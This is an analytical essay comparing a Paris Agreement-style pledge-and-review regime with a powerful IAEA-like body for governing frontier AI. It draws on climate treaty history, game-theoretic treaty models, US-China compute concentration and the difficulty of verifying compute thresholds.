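# The feasibility of a Paris-style agreement or a powerful independent oversight body for AI

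## The two proposals and what would make them feasible

Proposals for international governance of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) often use one of two designs. In the first, each country sets its own commitments, publishes them and reports its progress to the others, as countries have done on climate change under the 2015 Paris Agreement. In the second, governments create an independent international body with authority to inspect AI developers, restrict what they do or penalise them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. No global version of either design exists for AI. The feasibility of both depends mostly on the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading systems.

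The Paris Agreement follows a model called pledge and review. Each state sets its own commitments, reports on them and submits to review, but faces no penalty if it falls short. On climate, the pledge is a plan called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). An AI version might be a document in which a government states which models its companies must test before release, who runs the tests and how quickly a developer must report a serious accident. Other governments could call the document weak or point out that the tests never happened, but they could not rewrite it. A state that joins gives up some privacy and risks some embarrassment, but it still makes every decision about its own industry.

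A powerful independent body would take some of those decisions away. It would be independent if neither those it oversees nor any single government controlled its appointments, money, information or decisions. It would be powerful if it had legal authority, backed by consequences, to obtain information, inspect, restrict or penalise without the consent of the party concerned in each case. A state would consent once, when it joined, and inspectors could then enter a data centre even if the government objected at the time.

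A body can be independent and have no power. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to assess evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but they have no mandate to prescribe policy. The two designs can also be combined, with states writing their own pledges and outside inspectors checking them. For any proposal, it helps to ask who writes the obligation and who decides whether a state has met it.

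"Paris-style" refers only to the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty. Two AI initiatives also have "Paris" in their names. The Paris AI Action Summit, a meeting in February 2025, produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Paris Call is a 2026 declaration on AI security. French President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

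### From an atomic agency for AI to the Bridgetown summit

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for a new American agency to license large AI models, as Quartz reported. A week later Altman and fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far beyond human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed their models.

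The founders limited the agency's remit to risks to human existence, leaving individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and national governments could then impose it on their own territory. The strong design would thus start with pledges, and the founders did not explain what would then lead governments to accept an authority above their own.

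António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, and others suggested copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult. The paper predicted a "regime complex" instead, a patchwork of overlapping bodies with none having authority over the rest.

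The institutions the UN then created fit that description. Alongside the scientific panel, it set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States took part only at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office. Meanwhile, China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement that month. In the written consultations before Geneva, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Many states may therefore join an AI agreement for reasons that have little to do with the danger it is supposed to reduce.

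Guterres grew more insistent as the year went on. In September, the month Altman and two other industry leaders called for slower development, he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, he called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and support for countries that lack the means to apply them. Speaking to the Security Council a day later,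 he added common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

This is less like the 2023 proposal than it sounds. Three days before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the planned framework: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build up their national safety systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected a senior diplomat from the United States and experts from China. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres's wording doesn't specify who would appoint the overseers,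 what they could demand or what would happen to a state that refused. As Gill describes it, the framework is closer to pledge and review, with an ambition for oversight. Guterres, its sponsor, leaves office at the end of December.

### Why two countries matter most

Both designs target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Any fixed threshold in a treaty would need regular updating as models improve. Proposals often set the threshold in terms of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Large data centres are much harder to move than code or ideas, and they use a lot of electricity, which is why OpenAI's founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make an international authority workable.

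Compute is also concentrated in two countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China held 15%. An agreement between the two alone would cover 90% of that capacity, and one without them could cover only the remaining 10%.

The compute figures count known machines by location, so they would miss a secret facility, and they do not show who rents the capacity. Hardware also does not translate directly into models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China produced about a third of them with a much smaller share of the largest machines, which suggests that the compute figures understate its importance in AI.

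Some smaller players have a different kind of leverage. The panel found several steps in the supply of advanced chips where one company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. These companies' host governments could help or hinder a regime even if no frontier developer operates in their countries. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so a government's promise about frontier AI is mostly a promise about how its companies will behave.

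Concentration should make bargaining easier, since so few parties have to agree. But it also gives each party more to lose from breakout, a secret or sudden advance by another party beyond what the agreement allows. If the two powers agreed to cap the size of training runs and one secretly exceeded the cap, the other would have held back its own developers and might face a rival with a decisive military or economic advantage. A country that misses its climate target makes the planet slightly warmer for everyone, but it doesn't gain a comparable advantage over the countries that met theirs.

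### Joining, complying and reducing the danger

An arrangement for AI is fully feasible only if the leading powers would join it, they would comply with it, and their compliance would reduce the danger. People who argue about feasibility often consider only one of these conditions. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" because of the race between the United States and China. That race bears on whether the two countries would join and comply, but not on whether a regime would work if they did sign.

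A proposal can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A framework that asked governments to publish whatever safety policies they already had would attract many members and almost perfect compliance, but it would hardly change the risk. A treaty with unannounced inspections might reduce the risk a good deal if it took effect, but it might attract neither of the countries that matter. A cap on compute could achieve little even with full compliance, if developers learned to train equally dangerous models on fewer chips.

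### Barrett's trade-off, with numbers

An agreement can succeed on participation (how many states join), depth (how much they must change) and compliance (whether they do it). Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, explained why doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on another. No world government can make a state join or stay, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer keeping it to leaving. In 1994 Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow, with many members promising little, or deep but narrow, with a few promising a lot. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, climate negotiators have since confirmed the prediction "with depressing regularity".

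In a hypothetical group of ten equal countries, each unit of restraint takes 1 point from the country that exercises it and gives all ten countries 0.3 points of safety each. No country would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 1 point to gain 0.3. But each unit gives the group 3 points in total, so if every country supplied ten units, each would lose 10 points, gain 30 and finish 20 ahead.

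That treaty would lose most of its members. A country that left while the other nine stayed would save 10 points and lose only 3 points of safety. Even if being the only country outside a universal treaty also meant losing 3 points of standing, the country would still come out 4 points ahead, and the loss of standing disappears once several countries are outside. Countries keep leaving until four members remain, each giving up 10 points and receiving 12. Those four stay because, if one left, the other three would each give up 10 points and receive only 9, so they would abandon the treaty and the country that left would lose its net gain of 2 points too.

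If the agreement requires only three units from each country, a country that leaves saves 3 points and loses 0.9 points of safety, for a net gain of 2.1. It also loses 3 points of standing, which outweighs that gain, so all ten countries stay.

| Treaty | Members | Units from each | Total restraint | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, all join | 10 | 3 | 30 | 6 | no outsiders |
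| Deep, few join | 4 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 12 |
| Deep, all join (does not hold) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | no outsiders |

With these numbers, the narrow treaty produces more restraint, though its members do worse than the countries that stayed out. The shallow treaty would produce more if it could require five units without losing any members, which would take a loss of standing above 3.5 points. So neither type is better in general. In a later paper on consensus treaties, Barrett found that countries will often do better with broad and shallow treaties if the usual assumption about rational behaviour is weakened somewhat.

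The risk of losing standing deters countries from leaving a treaty openly, but not from cheating in secret, because a country that signs and quietly does nothing keeps its good name. Such a country saves 2.1 points under the shallow treaty and 7 under the universal deep one, so a deeper treaty has more need of verification, meaning checks by others that each party keeps its promises. If all ten signed the deep treaty and only two complied, total restraint would be 20 units, less than under the shallow treaty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that tightening the limits in the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, would achieve nothing by itself, and that its successor had to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do that, but Barrett doubted that restrictions strong enough to work would be credible or legitimate.

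Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can choose different levels, the trade-off vanishes for a broad class of problems, because keen states can do more without driving reluctant ones away. This favours the Paris design, since pledge and review lets states choose their own levels. But somebody must then judge whether a modest pledge reflects real constraints or mere convenience, and the government that wrote it usually knows more about that than anyone else.

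Narrow agreements are also harder to sustain for frontier AI than in the example, where the ten countries were equals and outsiders did the members no harm. Suppose instead that each outsider, by pulling ahead, reduces every member's payoff by half a point. Six outsiders then take 3 points from each of the four members, which turns a gain of 2 into a loss of 1, and the pact dissolves. The deep treaty now needs at least five members to be worth keeping. Two countries hold nine tenths of the largest machines, and neither has much reason to accept deep restraint while its rival remains outside.

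## How the Paris Agreement works and what it has achieved

Climate negotiators have also had to deal with the United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases. In the 1990s the United States would not accept limits on emissions unless China did too, and China, then much poorer, refused. Negotiators first tried a treaty with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Paris Agreement is largely a reaction to what went wrong with it.

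### Why negotiators gave up on binding targets

Kyoto set a legal limit on each industrialised country's emissions for 2008 to 2012, together about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. A few months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

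As a penalty, the protocol also required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left before the penalty could apply. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set targets for that period came into force on the last day of 2020.

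Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen's *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part met their obligations, although nine of them emitted more than their limits and bought credits to cover the difference. The collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had made many of the limits easy to meet. Kyoto's main weakness was that the largest emitters either had no target or had never joined.

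Governments failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol at the 2009 Copenhagen summit and submitted voluntary pledges instead. Negotiators then built the Paris Agreement around such pledges. A former co-chair of the talks, writing for the research institute IIED (2021), traced the idea of nationally determined contributions to a decision that the two co-chairs proposed in Warsaw in 2013. The word "contributions" was useful because it left open whether the pledges would be legally binding.

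The Obama administration wanted an agreement that the president could join without Senate approval, which requires a two-thirds majority for a treaty. This shaped the wording of the agreement. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets, which might have required a Senate vote. The French hosts treated the word as a drafting error and changed it to "should".

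### What the treaty requires

Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets a collective goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Under Article 4, each party writes its own nationally determined contribution (NDC) rather than being assigned a share of that goal, and submits a new one every five years. The UN climate secretariat publishes all NDCs in a registry. Under Article 4's progression rule, each new NDC is to go beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", as judged by the party itself.

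Article 13 requires each party to regularly provide an inventory of its emissions, prepared by agreed methods, and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Technical experts then review the report and identify areas for improvement, and the party takes part in a session at which other governments discuss its progress. The process must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Under rules that the parties adopted in 2018, the reviewers can point out that a country has left a category of emissions out of its inventory, but they may not judge whether its NDC is adequate.

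Every five years, in the global stocktake under Article 14, the parties assess whether their combined efforts are on course for the shared goal. Each government is supposed to take the result into account when it writes its next NDC. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and the next NDCs, mostly with targets for 2035, were due in 2025. The second stocktake began in November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. Because the parties assess adequacy only collectively, a government can agree that the world is doing too little without accepting that its own contribution is too small.

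Article 15 creates a compliance committee of experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report. It cannot open a case over a missed target or impose penalties.

The agreement as a whole is a binding treaty, but the obligations in it vary with the verbs:

| What a party is expected to do | Wording in the treaty | Legal force |
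|---|---|---|
| Submit an NDC every five years | "shall communicate" | Binding |
| Take domestic measures towards it | "shall pursue" | Binding as to effort |
| Achieve the target in it | "intends to achieve" | Not binding |
| Go further each time | "will represent a progression" | An expectation, though lawyers disagree |
| Adopt economy-wide cuts, if a developed country | "should continue taking the lead" | A recommendation |
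| Report emissions and undergo review | "shall" | Binding |

So a government probably breaks no rule if it promises a 50% cut, makes some effort and achieves 20%, but it does break one if it achieves 50% and never reports it. The International Court of Justice took a somewhat stricter view in a July 2025 advisory opinion. It held that governments do not have complete discretion over their NDCs, which must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal. But the opinion is not binding, and one party cannot take another to court under the agreement unless both have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

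### Who has pledged, and how much

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, though Iran, Libya and Yemen never ratified it and the United States has left. Many parties have missed its deadlines. Only about a dozen submitted their 2035 targets by the original deadline in February 2025. The UN then asked for them by the end of September, and 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets by that date, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The count reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from COP31. The draft also lists 140 first progress reports, which had been due almost two years earlier, and 112 completed expert reviews. Most governments do eventually carry out the binding procedures, even though nothing happens to those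 that are late.

The pledges fall far short of the goal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledged and necessary cuts each year, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the latest summary. If countries fully implemented their new NDCs, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below the 2025 level. Staying below 2°C would require a 24% cut. UNEP now considers a period above 1.5°C unavoidable, and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require a 45% cut.

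The UN climate secretariat estimates an even smaller cut. Its October 2026 synthesis covered the NDCs of 154 countries, which produce 71% of global emissions. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported that these NDCs would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Much of the difference from UNEP's figure probably comes from the baseline. The secretariat has usually measured cuts from 2019, and emissions rose between then and 2025, so the same level in 2035 is a smaller cut from 2019 than from 2025.

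The progression rule has not made countries cut emissions faster, partly because it is easy to satisfy. Suppose a country pledges to cut its emissions from 100 units in 2025 to 90 in 2030, and later pledges 80 for 2035. The second target counts as progress because it is lower than the first, but the country is still cutting by two units a year. The title of the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* indicates that the latest round of pledges as a whole follows much the same pattern.

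### Has the outlook improved since 2015?

Projected warming has fallen a good deal since the agreement, but the size of the fall depends on which projections are compared. The COP31 draft contrasted "more than 4°C", from some projections made before Paris, with about 2.6°C now. The first figure is for a world without the Paris pledges, and the second assumes that every country keeps its pledge in full. A fairer comparison would use projections from the same organisation that are either both based on policies or both based on pledges.

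Climate Action Tracker, a research group that also made projections at the time of the Paris summit, gives its current estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives UNEP's figures for 2024 and 2025, and Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) gives UNEP's figures for 2026.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Under current policies | If countries meet their NDCs |
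|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, December 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker report different kinds of figures. UNEP estimates a 66% chance that warming stays below 2.8°C, and Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, adds that warming has a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C. Climate Action Tracker uses a central estimate.

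Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under actual policies fell by 0.9°C in eleven years, while its projection under pledges hardly changed. Governments have more or less caught up with what they promised in 2015, but they have not promised much more. UNEP's figures show more improvement under the pledges, since in 2015 it expected 3–3.5°C of warming even if countries met them all. Both organizations agree that progress has stopped. Climate Action Tracker describes five years of stalled action, and its latest update projects slightly more warming under current policies. UNEP found in 2025 that changes in method explained 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement and that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. A year later it found that the newest NDCs had hardly made a difference.

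### How much credit the agreement deserves

Actual emissions are still rising, though more slowly than before 2015. According to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reproduced, they grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year afterwards, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. If the old rate had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 9%, or roughly 5 billion tonnes, higher. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others.

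Many things slowed that growth, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the Paris summit had failed. UNEP claimed in 2025 that the agreement had played a key role in lowering projected warming and spurring renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported. This claim has some support, because national climate policies reduce emissions and many governments wrote theirs while preparing or trying to meet an NDC. A common goal also gave courts, investors and campaigners a standard for judging governments and companies.

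But solar panels were already becoming much cheaper before 2015, thanks largely to German subsidies and Chinese factories. Since then, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Governments and companies would have bought much of this equipment without any treaty, because it saved them money or reduced their dependence on imported fuel. Older projections may also have been too pessimistic, in which case part of the apparent improvement only corrects a forecasting error. GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035* reports the UN's estimate that, before Paris, emissions were heading for a rise of 20–48% by 2035. That estimate comes from modelling a world without the agreement, so it too could be wrong if the modellers failed to foresee changes in technology.

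The 0.9°C improvement under current policies is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what the agreement has achieved so far. The agreement's share of that improvement is probably well above zero and well below the whole, but the available evidence does not allow a more precise figure. Its effect on procedure is much clearer. China and India must now submit regular targets and progress reports under the same framework as Europe, which they did not have to do before Paris.

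### Two American exits

Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and it leaves one year after giving notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but because of these delays it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a party again by February 2021. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took only a year because the three-year period had already passed. With it, the United States abandoned the pledges it had made in 2021 and 2024. Presidents could join and leave this easily because the agreement had not gone through the Senate.

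The United States had also missed its first target. It had pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 and fell short by several percentage points. Most other countries' targets are for 2030 or 2035, so it is too early to judge whether governments in general keep their pledges.

No other party left the agreement when the United States first withdrew. In September 2020, weeks before the United States left, China promised carbon neutrality before 2060, and in December the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40% emissions cut to 55%. The response to the second exit has been weaker. Most parties eventually submitted new NDCs, and in September 2025 China promised its first absolute emissions reduction, of 7–10% from its peak level by 2035. But Climate Action Tracker lists the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back their climate policies "at a staggering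 level". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the Antalya summit in November 2026 failed to agree on a proposed pact.

The US exit has a fairly small direct effect on temperature. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to warming in 2100. The agreement had no means of making the United States stay, but it could withstand the exit partly because other countries had their own reasons to continue, such as cleaner air, cheaper power and growing export industries.

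### Do pledges change what governments do?

In *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy* (2016), the American political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argue for starting with pledges. They distinguish coordination, in which each party gains by aligning with the others and has little reason to cheat, from cooperation, in which each makes sacrifices on the understanding that the others will too. Deep emission cuts require cooperation, which is hard to arrange while governments are unsure what the others want and what they can deliver.

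Suppose, for example, that two governments would each cut emissions by 20% if the other did, but neither knows that the other is willing. If somebody proposes a binding 20% cut, both may refuse, because each fears that it will make the cut and the other will cheat. If both instead pledge 5% and deliver it, each sees the other keep its pledge and may risk 10% the next time. Keohane and Victor thought that many such partial efforts could build confidence and gradually lead to deeper cooperation. They did not expect these decentralised efforts to solve the climate problem on their own.

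Their argument depends on the later steps going further than the first. Sceptics reply that pledges mostly record what governments would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply so often because most treaties require little that the states had not already planned to do.

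Some of the Paris record fits this description. When a country's NDC target would allow more emissions than its current policies are already expected to produce, Climate Action Tracker ignores the target and uses the policy projection, since such a target cannot be restraining emissions. Even after that adjustment, meeting every 2030 and 2035 target would lower projected warming by only 0.1°C compared with current policies. China's 2035 pledge drew the same criticism because many analysts expected its emissions to fall that far anyway.

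However, a small gap between pledges and policies could also mean that governments made demanding promises in 2015 and then changed their policies to keep them. The fall from 3.6°C to 2.7°C is consistent with this. To separate the two explanations, researchers have used experiments to compare what people do with and without a review.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then decided how much money to contribute to a common good. In some groups, players could also review one another and express approval or disapproval. Review raised targets and pledges more than contributions, and any increase in contributions was small. A laboratory game leaves out most of what might make review work between countries, such as voters,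 courts and ministries with a plan to defend, but it does isolate peer pressure, on which the agreement relies heavily.

Voters respond to foreign criticism, at least in surveys. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz presented Americans with scenarios in which other countries criticised the US government's record under the Paris Agreement. The criticism increased support for compliance, and it worked better against a government that had done part of what it promised than against one that had done nothing. A government could weaken the effect by responding to the criticism, and Democrats were more receptive than Republicans. Shaming therefore seems least effective against a government that has stopped trying and whose supporters do not mind, although that is where an international agreement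 would need it most.

The latest pledges were not much deeper than the earlier ones, which so far counts against Keohane and Victor's hope. In their defense, the review half of pledge and review has barely started. The first progress reports under the common rules were not due until the end of 2024, and by November 2026 just 80 parties had reached the stage at which other governments discuss their progress. Most governments wrote their 2035 targets before they could learn much from anyone else's review. The targets due in 2030 will be the first they write after a full round of reports and reviews.

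## Whether the Paris design fits AI

People who call for an AI version of the Paris Agreement like its breadth and regular updates, but they usually propose adding something to strengthen the promises made under it.

### The argument for an AI Paris Agreement

Ana Palacio (2026) makes the case most directly in *What AI Governance Demands*. Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004, first argues that AI improves much faster than laws, schools and public administrations can adapt, so rules that governments write once will soon be out of date. She adds that AI has become a source of national power, and that the United States and China each believe falling behind would leave them vulnerable. That belief encourages secrecy and haste, and makes each side reluctant to trust what the other says.

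Palacio therefore wants to combine features of the Paris Agreement and nuclear agreements. The Paris Agreement offers voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and broad participation, which suit a technology that keeps changing. Nuclear agreements show that governments that distrust one another also need testing, limits and verification. Palacio's "AI Paris Agreement" would contain common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and protection against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Independent testers would examine systems that might threaten cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making. Technical bodies would keep the rules current, and political bodies would be "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored".

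The weak step in this argument is assuming that verification will be available because it is needed. Palacio notes that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, that its output is hard to verify and that it spreads easily once it exists as software. So the features that make promises about AI hard to trust also make them hard to check. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI has no obvious equivalent material to measure.

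*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a paper from the National University of Singapore, reaches a similar design through different reasoning. It argues that the patchwork of national AI rules makes regulation unpredictable and creates security problems. A binding global treaty might fix that, but it may be untenable because countries differ so much in their interests and technical capacity. Since countries don't join when others impose goals on them, and complete freedom to choose their own goals doesn't produce results, the paper proposes a hybrid of shared global goals, voluntary commitments and accountability to other governments. Countries would phase it in, developing countries would get allowances and technical help, and different areas of AI would have separate layers of rules.

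The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, and the pledges countries chose for themselves under the Paris Agreement fall far short of its goal. An AI agreement that mixed the two approaches would not necessarily combine their strengths. It might impose enough obligation to put off the leading AI powers but too little to change what their companies do.

The climate model has some appeal in China too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) was written by an expert group convened there, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several foreign universities. It draws on the climate treaties as an example of governance that countries keep updating, and proposes a central role for the UN. The report isn't Chinese government policy, but it suggests that the comparison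 is acceptable in Beijing. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful, arguing that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, and that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the scientific panel than the treaty.

### Is Palacio's version still pledge and review?

Palacio's plan departs from the Paris design by having governments agree on definitions, thresholds and reporting duties together, and by letting a political body punish those that ignore them. Of the Paris Agreement's distinctive features, it would keep only the regular updating and the broad membership.

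Palacio does not say whether the plan's political body would act by consensus or by majority, and that choice determines how far the plan departs from pledge and review. If a government refuses to let independent testers examine a model and the body needs consensus, that government can block any measure against itself. The others can then only publicise the refusal, which amounts to pledge and review with better information. If a majority can act, they might cut the country off from chips or markets. That would make it a powerful oversight body, and calling it a Paris Agreement would not make it easier for Washington or Beijing to accept.

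Such mixtures are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine functions of the IAEA, the climate science panel and other institutions. A version with self-written pledges and outside testing is still pledge and review if publicity is the only penalty. This version gives the Paris design its best chance of working for AI.

### What each part would become

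| Part of the Paris design | On climate | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Warming well below 2°C | No frontier model in use without adequate safeguards against catastrophe |
| Pledge | A national emissions target | A national plan for testing, incident reports and protecting model weights |
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent | Compute, to decide which models the plan covers |
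| Progression | Lower emissions than last time | More models covered, deeper tests or faster reports |
| Review | Experts check the emissions inventory | Experts check the list of models, the tests and the incident log |
| Global stocktake | Analysts add up the pledges and project the warming | Scientists judge whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities |

A shared goal like Paris's 2°C limit would be hard to set for AI. Governments could choose a numerical goal, such as keeping the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in a million, but nobody can measure that chance. They could instead set a goal for procedure, such as outside testing of every frontier model. They could check whether they had met that goal, but they still wouldn't know how safe they were.

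Finding a common unit for AI is harder still. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so analysts can add up national pledges and estimate their effect on temperature. Such estimates allow the Center for American Progress' *Nationally Determined Contributions* to report that successive pledges have lowered projected warming. AI's closest equivalent is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on a chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

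These numbers identify models that deserve attention, but they don't measure how dangerous those models are. Two models can use the same amount of compute but differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers control them. And while a tonne of emissions saved in one country offsets a tonne emitted in another, a careful test in one country doesn't make up for a careless release elsewhere.

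Experts don't agree on where to draw the line either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and ways of verifying them. Only four specified thresholds, and their caps on training compute ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows by about as much in one five-year Paris cycle as the gap between the strictest and loosest caps.

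### One pledge through a full cycle

Suppose a fictional country, Norland, promises that an independent institute will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before release, and that developers will report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. Norland could draw on existing examples to set up the institute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

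A year later, Norland reports that its companies released nine models above the threshold and that the institute tested all nine. Developers reported 14 serious incidents, 13 of them on time. Foreign experts then review the report as they would a climate inventory.

The reviewers can read the law that put the pledge into effect and check whether the institute has staff and money. They can compare the nine models with the products that Norland's companies sell. If a company released a model on 3 March and the institute finished testing it on 20 March, the reviewers can tell from the dates that the pledge was broken. If newspapers covered an accident that is missing from the log, the reviewers can ask why.

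But they can't tell whether nine is the right number. A developer may have declared 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a tenth model that used 1.2 × 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking such a figure or of confirming that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Companies do not always track the exact figure, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so the developer may not know it either. A company may also use an eleventh model only internally, in which case the pledge doesn't apply to it.

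A company can also honestly stay below a training-compute threshold and still get frontier capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. The thresholds it reviewed apply only to training, so a model can become more capable by running longer on each question without coming under any new obligation.

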